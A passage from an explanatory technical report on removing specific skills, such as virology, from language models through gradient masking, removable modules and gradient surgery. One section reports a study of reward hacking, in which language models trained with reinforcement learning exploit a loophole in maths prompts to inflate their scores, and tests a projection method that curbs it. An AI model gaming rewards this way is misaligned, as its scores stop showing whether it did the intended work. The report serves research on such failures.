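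They could then steer the model by changing that one number. Four of the five steered samples in the paper turned to California or other states, including one that began "The California wine industry is the third largest industry in Florida." Ordinary language models also represent similar words in similar ways, so it isn't surprising that state names ended up close together. The experiment differs in that the developer chose the location in advance.

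The third experiment most closely resembled a real safety problem. Cloud and colleagues trained a 0.7-billion-parameter model on about 13 billion tokens of educational web text plus some virology papers. During training, they routed 20 tokens, including "virus", "RNA", "COVID" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. After deleting those neurons, they repaired the model with 32 steps of training on web text. They then trained it for 20 steps on two virology examples to see whether the skill came back. The lowest virology loss during this retraining was still 0.182 above its level before the deletion, while the loss on general text was 0.032 above. Perplexity was therefore about 20% higher on virology and 3% higher on general text.

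Excluding the 20 routed tokens from the calculation hardly changed the virology figure, which became 0.171. So the effect reached well beyond the labelled tokens, as expected from absorption.

But the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the repair used about 4 million tokens of varied web text, while the virology retraining repeated two examples. It is therefore unsurprising that general text recovered further. Retraining on the original training mixture instead gave a smaller gap, with virology about 0.1 above its old level and general text almost fully recovered. The experiment also had no filtered model of the same size for comparison. It supports the idea that masking moved some virology into the chosen neurons, but it doesn't show how much was left elsewhere.

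Cloud and colleagues reported that their results depended heavily on which tokens they routed, how large a region they used and how strong the masks were. They also thought the loss of general ability might be a sign of a flaw in how they had applied the idea.

### Selective Gradient Masking

Shilov and colleagues, including two of the original authors, published a revised version, Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), in December 2025. Before training starts, the developer reserves some attention heads and feedforward neurons in every layer rather than adding new components. In their largest model, with 254 million parameters, they reserved one of 32 heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons per layer.

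The division has to assign each weight individually, even within matrices that the two groups share. The dedicated weights of a reserved neuron are those that feed into it and those that carry its output onward. For a reserved head, they are the weights that compute what it attends to and the rows of the output matrix that multiply its output. By this count, the dedicated weights are less than 2% of the model. All other weights are shared, usually including the embeddings.

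Training then treats the data in three groups.

| Data | Forward pass | Backward pass | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled forget | Whole network | Gradients for shared weights set to zero | Dedicated only |
| Unlabelled | Whole network | Normal | All |
| Labelled retain | Dedicated weights set to zero | Normal | Shared only |

In the Wikipedia experiment, where biology was the skill to remove, Shilov and colleagues labelled all articles classified as biology, about 4% of the tokens, as forget data. They put a random 10% of the remaining text in the retain group and left the other 90% unlabelled, so most of the training was ordinary, with no gradients masked. The unlabelled group also contained whatever biology the classifier missed, which absorption is supposed to draw into the dedicated weights.

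SGTM's treatment of retain data prepares the model for ablation by regularly making the shared weights work without the weights that will be removed. In Expand, Route, Ablate, the new neurons took part in every prediction during training, so the old ones never had to work without them. SGTM's results therefore can't be credited to gradient masking alone.

In models trained on Wikipedia, SGTM removed more biology knowledge than filtering did at any given level of general performance, and the ablated model relearned biology as slowly as a strictly filtered one. The loss in general ability was equivalent to training with about 5% less computation.

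### Masking parameters instead of activations

SGTM's most important technical change is that it masks the gradients of weights. Cloud and colleagues had masked the gradients of activations, the numbers that neurons output. SGTM calculates every gradient normally, then sets those of the shared weights to zero just before the update.

A chain of three weights shows the difference. Let b be a dedicated weight in an early layer. Its output goes into a shared neuron in a later layer through a shared weight w₁, and the neuron's activation h goes on to the output through another shared weight w₂:

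h = w₁ × b × x and output = w₂ × h

When x = b = w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0.5, the output is 0.5. If the right answer is 1 and the loss is again half the squared error, the gradients on a forget example are as follows.

| Method | b (dedicated) | w₁ (shared) | w₂ (shared) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No masking | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.5 |
| Masking the activation h | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Masking the shared parameters | −0.25 | 0 | 0 |

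Masking the activation protects w₁, but it also stops b from learning, because the gradient for b has to pass back through h. Meanwhile, w₂ still learns from the forget data, because it lies between h and the loss and its gradient never passes through the mask. In this chain, the dedicated weight stays fixed while a shared weight learns the skill, the reverse of what the developer wanted. Masking the parameters gives b its full, correct gradient and leaves both shared weights unchanged.

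The problem is less severe in a real transformer, because gradients can also reach the early layers through the residual stream. Under activation masking, the dedicated weights still learn something, but from an incomplete gradient that leaves out how later shared neurons use their output. The leak through w₂ remains, and in each layer it affects the matrix that carries the neurons' outputs back to the residual stream. If attention heads are masked in the same way, it affects their output matrix too. The original method also left some layers unmasked, so those layers learned from forget data.

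Shilov and colleagues compared the variants on the Wikipedia task with the same number of reserved heads and neurons. At the end of training, the version with activation-gradient masks had losses on biology and other text close to those of a model trained on filtered data 20% of the way through its run. SGTM did much better. SGTM also closes the leaks in the unmasked layers, so two intermediate variants help to separate the effects. One kept SGTM's parameter masks but let all the output matrices learn from every example. The other also let the attention heads learn from every example, which makes it closely resemble the memorization sinks of Ghosal and colleagues. Both ended up better than SGTM at general text, but at a given level of general performance they removed less biology than either SGTM or filtering, so closing the remaining routes into the shared weights evidently improved the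 trade-off despite some loss of general ability.

The variant closest to a structural alternative set the shared heads and neurons to zero in the forward pass on forget data, so the reserved ones had to predict biology text with little help. Its trade-off between removing biology knowledge and keeping general ability was about as good as that of simple filtering, but it needed more computation to reach it. SGTM performed better than this variant, which fits the argument that dedicated weights learn better when the rest of the network stays active, although the variant also had the leak through the output matrices. All of these tests used models far smaller than commercial ones.

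Later methods apply the masks to other kinds of component. In reinforcement learning, *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) trains two adapters together, one to be kept and one to be removed. When a training example shows unwanted behaviour, the method blocks the update to the first adapter and doubles the update to the second. Roland and colleagues route gradients into auxiliary modules within a language model. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies selective masking to an existing mixture-of-experts model, with the attention layers and embeddings frozen. Hazardous text updates only a set of removable experts, and general text updates only the original ones. The router cannot send general text to the removable experts.

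## Methods that combine both

*Selective modularity*, a research agenda on gradient routing, argues that structural routing and gradient masking combine naturally in the same model. It suggests putting the unwanted skill in a module with a gate, a number that multiplies the module's output, and using gradient masks to decide what the module learns. If the gate was sometimes near zero during training, the network has already had to work without the module, so deleting the module should do less damage.

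Cloud and colleagues built a small hybrid of the two methods in 2024. Their agent for a grid game had two expert networks and a gate. Whenever the trainer could see which kind of square the agent had reached, the update went only to the expert for that kind.

The agenda also describes a conflict between absorption and gating. Absorption requires the dedicated weights to be active on unlabelled forget data, so it cannot happen if a gate shuts the module off on those data. Cloud and colleagues say this is why DEMix fails when labels are missing, since it runs only one expert per layer on each document. A combined method therefore has to train without the module often enough to make deletion safe, but keep it active wherever forget data might be present.

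### GRAM: a permanent core and removable modules

The most developed hybrid is GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), which Roland and colleagues published in July 2026. Most of them work at AE Studio, which collaborated with Anthropic on the project. Anthropic has not applied the method to its production models.

GRAM keeps the attention layers and embeddings of an ordinary transformer. In every layer, it adds several small feedforward networks next to the usual large one. The large network is the core, and each small one is a module for one skill. The output of the layer is

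h_out = Σ m_i × E_i(h_in), where m_1 = 1 and every other m_i is 0 or 1

Here E_1 is the core, which is always active, and E_2 to E_N are the modules. The data label sets the switches m_i during training, and the developer sets them afterwards. The network has no learned router. For a user cleared only for virology, the developer turns on the virology module and leaves the others off or deletes them. The core, attention layers and embeddings are the shared weights, and the modules are the dedicated weights.

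Each training batch (a group of examples that produces one update) contains either skill text or general text.

- On *skill text*, such as virology, the shared weights and the virology module compute the output together. The module always learns from the batch. The shared weights learn from it with probability p_as, and otherwise the program masks their gradients.
- On *general text*, the shared weights always compute and learn. With probability p_cr, one module picked at random also computes and learns. Otherwise the core trains alone, exactly as it will run after ablation.

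The shared weights and each module have separate optimizers, which turn gradients into weight updates. Common optimizers keep a running average of past gradients, so they can move a weight even when its current gradient is zero. Separate optimizers let the training program skip updating a group of weights altogether.

GRAM allows some leakage on purpose, because specialist text also teaches things that are useful elsewhere, and p_as controls how much. In the two-weight model, a forget example always moves b, and moves a by the same amount on a fraction p_as of the steps. With small steps, a ends near p_as / (1 + p_as), which is 0 for p_as = 0, about 0.23 for p_as = 0.3, and about 0.33 for p_as = 0.5. When p_as is 1, a ends at 0.5, as in ordinary training.

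### The compute ratio

Roland and colleagues report their results as compute ratios. They train a baseline, an ordinary transformer that learns from all the data, and measure its loss about 100 times along the way. They then fit a smooth curve to these measurements and find the point at which the baseline reached the loss of the tested model:

compute ratio = (baseline steps to reach the tested model's loss) / (baseline steps in the full run)

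Suppose the baseline trains for 10,000 steps, and its loss on virology text is 3.66 after 2,500 steps, 3.41 after 5,000 and 3.18 at the end. A model with a loss of 3.66 has a compute ratio of 0.25, and a model with a loss of 3.41 has a ratio of 0.5. The baseline's loss fell about as much in the second interval as in the first, but took twice as many steps to do so. The researchers convert losses to compute ratios because equal differences in loss can reflect very different amounts of training. For a model with a loss below 3.18, they extend the baseline's loss curve past the end of the run, which gives a ratio above 1.

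The ratio should be near 1 for general text and for the skills a version keeps. For removed skills, a lower ratio is better, and the target is the ratio of a model trained on filtered data.

### Children's stories

The first test used models of 26 million parameters and 2 million synthetic children's stories on 48 topics. Four topics served as the removable skills: deadlines, alien encounters, bygone eras and cultural traditions. GRAM's core was slightly narrower than the baseline's feedforward network, so that the core plus one module matched the baseline's width. The researchers set p_as to 0.3 and p_cr to 0.5.

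The comparison covered five versions of the model, one with none of the four topics and four with one topic each. GRAM produced all five from one training run. The table gives average compute ratios.

| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| LoRA on a frozen base | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 |

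The differences between GRAM and filtering are within the variation between runs. LoRA did worse on general stories, at least partly because all the single-run methods were given the same total amount of computation, so training the adapters left less for the base model. DEMix, which has no permanent core, was poor at everything, so its low figure on removed topics doesn't count as a success.

The ablated GRAM model also wrote coherent stories in the published samples, whereas Expand, Route, Ablate produced broken sentences. One sample opens with a boy who wakes to a strange whirring outside his home. The model continued the story with a small glowing alien when the alien module was on, and with tiny robots working in the fields when it was off.

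Roland and colleagues then varied p_as, which gives the most direct evidence of what masking adds to structural routing. At p_as = 1, GRAM masks nothing and becomes a purely structural method. The ratio for removed topics was 0.89, well above the 0.78 of filtering. At p_as = 0, where the shared weights never learn from labelled skill text, it was 0.69. Full masking also lowered the ratio for general stories from 0.97 to 0.90 and the ratio for kept topics from 1.04 to 0.88, so part of the extra removal was probably a general loss of ability.

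Ghosal and colleagues object that gradient masking eliminates joint learning just as separate experts do. As they would predict, full masking made the model worse at the text it was supposed to handle. But masking is adjustable, and at p_as = 0.3, GRAM removed about as much of the unwanted skill as filtering did and performed similarly on everything else.

The other probability, p_cr, affects how well the core works with and without modules. When p_cr was 0, the core alone scored 0.98 on general stories, but turning on a module lowered this to 0.87, because the modules had never trained on general text. When p_cr was 1, the core had always trained with a module, and its score without one fell to 0.79. When p_cr was between 0.4 and 0.8, the core scored around 0.93 with or without a module.

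The method also worked with more removable topics. The researchers raised the number of these topics from 4 to 20 while keeping their combined share of the training text at one fifth. The ratio stayed at about 0.88 for general stories and about 0.9 for kept topics. For removed topics, it rose somewhat but stayed between 0.65 and 0.74.

### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

Story topics are easy to tell apart and are not dangerous, so the next test made the four skills from the adapter comparison removable instead, with Lisp standing in for a company's private code. The models had 800 million parameters and trained on about 16 billion tokens of general text, mostly educational web pages and computer code. Each skill made up about 0.25% of the training text and had a module of 49 million weights. The general text included ordinary scientific papers in the same format as the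 specialist ones. Without them, a model could have seemed to lack knowledge of virology when it was only unfamiliar with the format.

When every label was present, GRAM roughly matched the separately filtered models on general text, kept skills and removed skills, and it resisted relearning about as well. With the virology module on, the compute ratio for virology was about 0.98. The developer can also give partial access to a skill by multiplying its module's output by a number between 0 and 1. As this number rose, the skill steadily returned, and performance on general text did not change.

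Roland and colleagues also looked at which words became harder to predict after ablation. In one sentence about a herpes virus, the loss rose mainly on specialist terms such as "latency" and "viral", and hardly at all on ordinary words. They chose the sentences by hand, so this example only illustrates the average results.

LoRA on a frozen base did about as well as GRAM in this test. An earlier conference abstract by Roland and colleagues reported that the method, then called GR-MoE, preserved skills better than LoRA, but the July paper found no clear advantage in its main comparison. So when the labels are complete, a developer gains little by masking gradients throughout pretraining instead of adding adapters to a clean base. GRAM had clearer advantages when half the labels were missing and when a user needed several skills at once.

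The type of module doesn't seem to explain those differences. Low-rank modules and small feedforward networks gave similar results under GRAM, as they did when trained on a frozen base. The choice between the two training procedures made a larger difference.

### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

The researchers repeated the experiment at seven model sizes, each with about 20 tokens of general text per parameter and 1% as much skill text. At each size they compared GRAM, LoRA and a filtered model, all in the version that keeps virology but lacks the other three skills.

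GRAM, like LoRA, stayed close to the filtered model throughout. For all three methods, the compute ratio for removed skills fell as the models grew, while performance on general text stayed near the baseline. Roland and colleagues tentatively suggest that small models improve on specialist text mostly by learning ordinary language, which general text also teaches. Larger models learn more field-specific material, so they fall further behind the baseline when the specialist text is missing.

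Roland and colleagues caution that larger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. The compute ratio compares each model with a baseline of its own size, and training the 5-billion-parameter baseline took roughly 10,000 times as much computation as training the smallest one. A model learns far more virology from half of that run than from half of the smallest one. Whether a model could help someone build a weapon depends on its absolute ability. The researchers measured how well their models predicted text but did not test whether they could carry out dangerous tasks.

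The 5-billion-parameter GRAM model also departed from the trend, doing better than predicted on virology, the skill it was keeping. Roland and colleagues trace this to a change in training. To fit a large batch into memory, training programs process it in pieces and add up the gradients before each update. In the smaller GRAM runs, all the pieces in an update followed the same routing decision. This held back the modules, so the researchers compensated by sampling skill text three or four times as often. For the largest model, they switched to a procedure that mixes different kinds of text in each update and keeps their gradients separate, but they kept the extra sampling.

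A check at 200 million parameters, without extra sampling, supports this explanation. The new procedure raised the ratio for kept skills from 0.75 to 1.11 and left the ratio for removed skills at about 0.7. In their graph of the scaling results, the researchers drew a dotted line to their guess at the expected value for 5 billion parameters. They also trained only one model of each kind at that size. The run is decent evidence that removal still works at 5 billion parameters, but weak evidence of how well GRAM keeps a skill compared with filtering.

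### Two separate choices

The table shows which weights five of the methods use for computation and which they update. For DEMix, it describes the version that Cloud and colleagues tested, which has one forget expert and one retain expert.

| Method | Labelled forget data | Unlabelled data | Retain data |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEMix | Compute: shared weights and forget expert. Learn: the same. | Same as retain data. | Compute: shared weights and retain expert. Learn: the same. |
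| LoRA on a frozen base | Compute: base and the skill's adapter. Learn: adapter only. | Same as retain data. | Compute: base. Learn: base, before the freeze.* |
| NULLs | Compute: backbone and the source's sinks. Learn: the same. | No rule, since every document needs a source identifier. | Compute: backbone and the source's sinks. Learn: the same. |
| SGTM | Compute: all weights. Learn: dedicated weights only. | Compute: all weights. Learn: all weights. | Compute: shared weights. Learn: shared weights. |
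| GRAM | Compute: shared weights and the skill's module. Learn: the module always, shared weights with probability p_as. | Compute: all weights. Learn: all weights. | Compute: shared weights, plus a random module with probability p_cr. Learn: the same. |

*After the freeze, Roland and colleagues also mixed general text into each adapter's training, where only the adapter learned from it.

The methods differ in how much the shared weights may learn from labelled forget data. In DEMix and NULLs they learn from all of it, in GRAM from some of it, and in SGTM and LoRA from none. Shilov and colleagues note that SGTM and LoRA are similar because in both the whole network computes the output but only a chosen part learns. Freezing a base amounts to masking its gradients on every example for a whole phase of training. A developer can also combine a frozen base with selective masks, as *Gradient Routing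 Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* does with its two adapters.

The other choice is when the dedicated weights are active, which matters most for unlabelled data. SGTM and LoRA treat labelled forget data alike, but they differ on a virology paper that was never labelled. With LoRA, the base learns from the paper before any virology adapter exists, so absorption is impossible. Absorption can occur in SGTM and GRAM because their dedicated weights are active when the model trains on the paper. None of these methods applies a gradient mask to that paper, so the difference comes from the forward pass. But dedicated weights that are active on all unlabelled text also learn from the harmless part of it, so ablating them may remove some general knowledge along with the skill.

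## What multi-task learning shows about editing gradients

Researchers in multi-task learning were editing gradients in shared weights well before anyone used masks to isolate a skill. They train one network to do several tasks at once, such as labelling the objects in a street scene and estimating how far away they are. They want the network to do all of them well and don't plan to delete any task, but their work is relevant to isolation because they have tried both editing gradients and giving tasks their own layers.

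### Why tasks interfere

Suppose two tasks share some weights, and write g₁ and g₂ for their gradients on those weights. A small training step on task 1 changes the loss on task 2 by about

change in L₂ ≈ −η (g₁ · g₂)

where the dot product g₁ · g₂ multiplies the matching entries of the two gradients and adds up the results. If it is positive, a step on one task also helps the other. If it is negative, progress on one task comes at the other's expense. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, call the gradients conflicting in that case. The cosine of the angle between them is then negative, so they point more than 90 degrees apart.

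Conflict between two tasks' gradients does no harm by itself, since a small enough descent step on their sum still lowers the total loss. Yu and colleagues argue that it does harm when two other conditions also hold: one gradient is much larger than the other and dominates the sum, and the loss surface curves sharply, so a step helps the dominant task less than its gradient predicts and hurts the other task more.

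### Projecting a conflicting gradient

Their remedy is called PCGrad, short for projecting conflicting gradients. It is a kind of gradient surgery, the general name for altering the gradients of several tasks so that they conflict less. When the dot product is negative, PCGrad removes from each gradient the part that points against the other:

g₁′ = g₁ − (g₁ · g₂ / ‖g₂‖²) g₂

Here ‖g₂‖² is the squared length of g₂. Swapping the labels in the formula gives g₂′, and the update uses the sum of g₁′ and g₂′. Gradients that don't conflict stay unchanged.

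For example, two shared weights might have a gradient of (1, 0) for a task the developer wants to keep and (−1, 1) for an unwanted skill. The dot product is −1 and the kept task's gradient has length 1, so projection changes the skill's gradient to (−1, 1) + (1, 0) = (0, 1). This is perpendicular to the kept task's gradient, so a small step along it leaves the kept task's loss unchanged to first order. But the step still changes the second shared weight, and the network learns the skill there. Gradient masking would replace (−1, 1) with (0, 0), so the network would learn the skill only in the weights dedicated to it.

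PCGrad also projects the kept task's gradient, which becomes (0.5, 0.5). Some later methods project only one of the two gradients. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025), for example, projects the user task's gradient away from the safety-training gradient and leaves the safety-training gradient unchanged. The table compares the options for one small step, with changes in loss given as multiples of the learning rate.

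| Treatment of the two gradients | Combined gradient | Change in kept task's loss | Change in unwanted skill's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (0, 1) | 0 | −1 |
| Project the skill's gradient only | (1, 1) | −1 | 0 |
| PCGrad, projecting both | (0.5, 1.5) | −0.5 | −1 |
| Mask the skill's gradient | (1, 0) | −1 | +1 |

PCGrad works well for multi-task learning here, since the kept task improves, which it did not under the plain sum, and the skill improves as fast as before. But the skill's improvement means that PCGrad fails to isolate it. One-sided projection leaves the skill's loss unchanged in this step only because the changes to the two weights have opposite effects on that loss, which cancel. The second weight still moves in the direction that helps the skill, and it can keep moving that way after the kept task stops moving the first weight.

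Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, proved a result that makes this general. PCGrad always amounts to multiplying each task's gradient by some factor, and the factor is never below 1. In the example, its combined gradient equals 2 × (1, 0) + 1.5 × (−1, 1), so the unwanted skill gets more weight than it had in the plain sum. (An optimizer such as Adam rescales the update afterwards, which can change these proportions.)

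Reducing conflict between gradients is therefore a different aim from isolating a skill. If the gradients for virology and ordinary biology point the same way, PCGrad changes neither, and the shared weights learn both subjects. That is ideal for a network that should know both, but it is the hardest case for a developer who wants to delete one. PCGrad's projection can also block learning that masking would allow. When two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, PCGrad reduces both to zero and the kept task stops improving, whereas masking the unwanted skill's gradient would let the kept task continue to improve.

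### The case for a plain weighted sum

PCGrad's value is disputed even for multi-task learning, the purpose it was designed for, although the original results were strong. On a set of 20 image-classification tasks, Yu and colleagues reported 71% accuracy for a single network trained with PCGrad and 67.7% for separate networks. A routing network, which sends each task through its own choice of modules, reached 74.7%, and adding PCGrad to its shared weights raised this to 77.5%. In simulated robot-arm tasks, an agent trained with PCGrad learned all ten tasks in one set and about 70% of the fifty in another, while ordinary joint training learned less than half of each set.

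Two groups independently challenged results like these in 2022. Kurin and colleagues compared PCGrad and several rivals with the simplest method, which adds up the task losses and trains on the total. They used three image benchmarks and the same robot-arm tasks, and they gave the simple method standard single-task training techniques, such as early stopping and penalties on large weights. No specialised method consistently beat it. Kurin and colleagues think the simple method had done badly in the earlier robot experiments because nobody had put the rewards for different tasks on a common scale. On the fifty-task set, PCGrad's average was slightly higher, but the difference was not significant, and its runs took more than a week, while the simple method's took about 15 hours. On CelebA, a benchmark in which a network predicts 40 attributes of celebrity photographs, PCGrad was roughly 35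 times slower because it computed a separate gradient for every attribute.

*Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) varied the weights in the sum. The study trained translation models from English into two languages at once, keeping the models small so that the languages would compete for capacity. For each pair of languages, it trained 54 models, combining nine sampling rates with six learning rates, and plotted the best trade-offs between the two losses. With French and Chinese, and with French and German, PCGrad and the other specialised methods matched these trade-offs but never improved on them. Changing how often each language was sampled could have produced the same results. With French and Romanian, where Romanian had far less data, a sampling split of about 30 to 70 did better on held-out text than any of the specialised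 methods.

Xin and colleagues' CelebA results suggest how the earlier gains might have arisen. The weighted sum had a test error of 9.23% and PCGrad 9.35%, but published figures for PCGrad on this benchmark ranged from 8.69% to 10.01%. Tuning had a much larger effect than the choice of method. In the translation experiments, shifting a coarse grid of three learning rates changed the results six to seven times as much as changing the random seed. A new method can therefore appear better because researchers tuned the baseline less carefully. Xin and colleagues also found a better use for the computation that separate gradients require. A translation model four times as deep, trained on a plain weighted sum, ran about as fast as the small model with separate gradients and gave better trade-offs throughout.

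One reply is that a specialised method could in principle find a solution that no choice of weights would produce. If every loss is convex (bowl-shaped), a weighted sum with the right weights can reach any of the best trade-offs, but the losses of neural networks aren't convex. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) shows that even for linear networks, weighted sums cannot in general reach them all. A more practical reply is that finding good weights takes a lot of computation. *AutoScale* (2025) makes this point, though it accepts that weighted sums match or beat specialised methods in large experiments, and Xin and colleagues concede the same about their own search for weights.

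None of this counts against gradient masking, because no weighted sum can do what masking does. A weighted sum multiplies a task's gradient by the same number in every weight. Setting that number to 0 for forget data is equivalent to filtering the data out, while any number above 0 lets the shared weights learn from the data too. Masking multiplies the gradient from forget data by 0 in the shared weights and by 1 in the dedicated ones. But the 2022 results are a warning for studies of isolation, because an undertuned filtering baseline could make an isolation method look better than it is.

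### Conflict in language models

How much gradient surgery can help depends on how strongly the gradients conflict. Projection removes a fraction of each gradient equal to the size of the cosine between them, so a cosine of −0.02 changes each gradient by 2%. A lemma in *Learning Zero-Shot Subject-Driven Video Generation Using 1% Compute* (2025) gives a similar result for the combined update, and gradient surgery brought only marginal gains to the paper's video model. *PiKE* (2025) treats language-model pretraining as another setting with little conflict, so it leaves the gradients alone and adjusts how often training samples from each source. It beat every baseline at four model sizes from 110 million to 1 billion parameters. This method is close to what Xin and colleagues recommended, except that the task weights change during training.

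The evidence for gradient surgery is stronger in reinforcement learning, which trains a model on scores for its own answers. Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, trained models on mathematics and open-ended chat together. They applied the PCGrad rule separately within each module, such as the attention weights of one layer, so that a conflict in one module didn't alter the updates to the others. The table gives average benchmark scores.

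| Training method | Llama, 8 billion parameters | Qwen, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mixing | 25.9 | 40.4 |
| Surgery on the whole gradient | 30.1 | 44.2 |
| Surgery module by module | 30.2 | 44.9 |

With two tasks, nearly all of the gain came from gradient surgery itself, and applying it module by module added little. Chat improved the most, while Llama's mathematics score was slightly lower than with plain mixing. The modular version helped more when Cai and colleagues added a third task, instruction following. Llama then scored 27.3 with plain mixing, 30.3 with surgery on the whole gradient and 32.6 with the modular version.

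Cai and colleagues also varied the proportions of the data. Even when 90% of the prompts were mathematics, Qwen remained behind a model trained on mathematics alone, so they conclude that changing the mix can't remove the interference. This doesn't quite answer the 2022 challenge, because they tried only a few ratios, took most of their training settings from earlier work, and compared surgery with an even mix. A search like Xin and colleagues' might have narrowed the gap. Still, a gain of more than four points on two models is the best evidence so far that surgery can help a language model.

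Gradient conflicts also seem to be spread unevenly across a network. *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2026) reports that conflicts between languages concentrate in a few layers. Large training runs already divide their gradients into blocks, and the paper's method corrects conflicts within those blocks, so the computer never has to store a complete gradient for every language.

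However, measured gradient conflict can be a poor guide to the final result. *Does Gradient Conflict Predict the Understanding–Generation Trade-off?* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used a small artificial test bed in which one transformer learned both to answer questions about coloured grids and to draw the grids from descriptions. Across 63 training configurations, which used seven ways of combining the gradients, the amount of conflict early in training was only weakly related to the final score, with a rank correlation of −0.20 and a 95% interval from −0.46 to 0.08. In a separate experiment, the researchers suppressed the conflict by increasing amounts, and the final trade-off between the tasks stayed flat. MGDA, the method with the least frequent conflict at the end of training, averaged 0.69 on the two tasks, compared with 0.81 for simply adding the gradients. Jiang and colleagues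 caution that their test bed can't settle what happens in full-sized models. Still, it shows that lower conflict need not mean better learning, so conflict scores would be a doubtful way to judge even ordinary multi-task training, let alone isolation.

### Giving the conflicting layers to separate tasks

PCGrad corrects each update, but the tasks still share the same weights, so the next batch can produce the same conflict again. *Recon* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2023) instead changes the network in three steps.

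1. Train the network normally for a while and record, for each shared layer, how often the tasks' gradients conflict beyond a chosen threshold.
2. Give every task its own copy of the layers with the most conflict.
3. Train the modified network from scratch.

A copied layer gets gradients from only one task, so those gradients can't conflict. Conflict also fell in the layers that stayed shared. On a benchmark that combines pictures of clothing with handwritten digits, 12.6% of the gradient pairs had a cosine below −0.01 under ordinary joint training. PCGrad reduced this to 12.1% and Recon to 3.8%. Copying the same number of randomly chosen layers raised it to 19.2% and lowered accuracy, so the improvement didn't come from the extra weights alone.

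Across five image benchmarks, Recon made less than 13% of the shared parameters task-specific, but with 40 tasks, keeping a copy for each task increased the model's size by 57%. Recon picked much the same layers across datasets and stages of training, which suggests that the choice depends mainly on the architecture. A developer could therefore search for the layers once and reuse the result for the same architecture.

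These "severe" conflicts were tiny by most standards. Only 1.25% of the gradient pairs in joint training had a cosine below −0.03, so projection usually had little to remove, although conflict within single layers may have been stronger. On CityScapes, a set of street scenes, Recon cut the relative error in estimated depth from 116 to 43, while PCGrad left it at 114.5. But the joint-training baseline weighted both losses equally, and Xin and colleagues found that most of the best trade-offs on this dataset came from weighting the object-labelling loss below 0.2. Better weights might have achieved part of Recon's gain. The fall in conflict is firmer evidence than the accuracy gains that changing a network's structure can remove a problem that gradient edits have to keep correcting.

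Recon comes closer to isolation than PCGrad because it gives each task its own weights, which a developer could delete. But it separates only the layers where the tasks' gradients conflict strongly, so whatever two tasks learn without conflict stays in the shared layers. Shi and colleagues found that copying layers with only mild conflict made the results worse, because some of those layers were helping the tasks learn what they had in common. If one of the tasks is a hazardous skill, the developer may need to remove some of what it has in common with the others.

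The same limit applies to a structural method for language models. *Ensembles of Low-Rank Expert Adapters* (2025) first trains one LoRA adapter on all the fine-tuning data. It then groups the examples by gradient direction, usually into eight to ten groups, and continues training a separate copy of the adapter on each group. For a new question, it weights the adapters by how closely the question's gradient matches each group. This ensemble beat a single adapter trained on all the data. But every copy starts from an adapter trained on the whole dataset, so deleting one group's copy would leave much of what was learned from that group in the others.

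### Keeping updates within trusted directions

Projection can also restrict learning when there is no second task to protect. In reinforcement learning, a model sometimes earns a high score through a shortcut without doing the intended work, which researchers call reward hacking. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, compared a run that learned such a shortcut with a clean one. They measured the main direction in which each weight matrix had moved by step 20 and by step 80. The two directions had a similarity of about 0.8 in the clean run, where 1 means identical, and about 0.2 lower in the hacking run.

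Their method, trusted-direction projection, tries to prevent this drift. The developer first trains the model briefly on clean examples and records how each weight matrix changes. A standard decomposition (the singular value decomposition) splits that change into directions and ranks them by size. The method keeps the top K output directions as the columns of a matrix U, and replaces every later gradient G with

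G′ = U Λ Uᵀ G

where Λ is a diagonal matrix that gives more weight to the directions along which clean training moved the weights furthest. Anything in G outside these directions disappears.

PCGrad does nearly the reverse, removing the part of a gradient that lies along another task's gradient and keeping the rest. If updates are restricted to the trusted direction (1, 0), a gradient of (−1, 1) becomes (−1, 0), whereas PCGrad turned it into (0, 1). The second weight no longer changes, but the update can still move backwards along the trusted direction, because the restriction limits the weights to a line without controlling which way they move along it.

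Deng and colleagues tested this on a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, using mathematics problems whose prompts contained a loophole. With ordinary training, the score that the loophole could inflate rose to about 0.9 within 50 steps. With one trusted direction per matrix, it didn't reach that level in 400 steps, and with five or ten directions it stayed below that level for about 200. After two passes through the data, the true score, measured with the loophole closed, was 0 for ordinary training and for two rival methods that smooth the updates, and between 0.51 and 0.53 for the three projected versions.

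The delay is large, but the evidence comes from a preliminary workshop paper with one model and one kind of loophole. If the stated batch size counts individual answers, two passes come to about 190 steps, so the scores for five and ten directions stop roughly where those runs began to exploit the loophole. Trusting more directions lets the model learn more freely but also makes the shortcut easier to learn. Any part of the shortcut that fits within the trusted directions goes into the same weights as the mathematics, so the developer has no separate component to delete afterward.

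## What mixture-of-experts models show about specialization

Mixture-of-experts models have many separate feedforward networks, called experts, in each layer, and a small router picks a few of them for every token. Developers adopted the design because it lets a model have many weights but use only a fraction of them on each token. If each expert learned one subject during ordinary training, a developer could find the virology experts and delete them. DEMix came close to this by assigning an expert to each domain in advance, but most models learn the assignment during training.

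### The learned router

The router is usually a single matrix W with one row per expert. For a token with internal representation h, the layer computes

scores = W h, p = softmax(scores), output = Σ p_i × E_i(h)

where softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, and the sum covers only the k experts with the highest p. OLMoE, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, has 64 experts per layer and uses 8 for each token. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b has 32 and uses 4.

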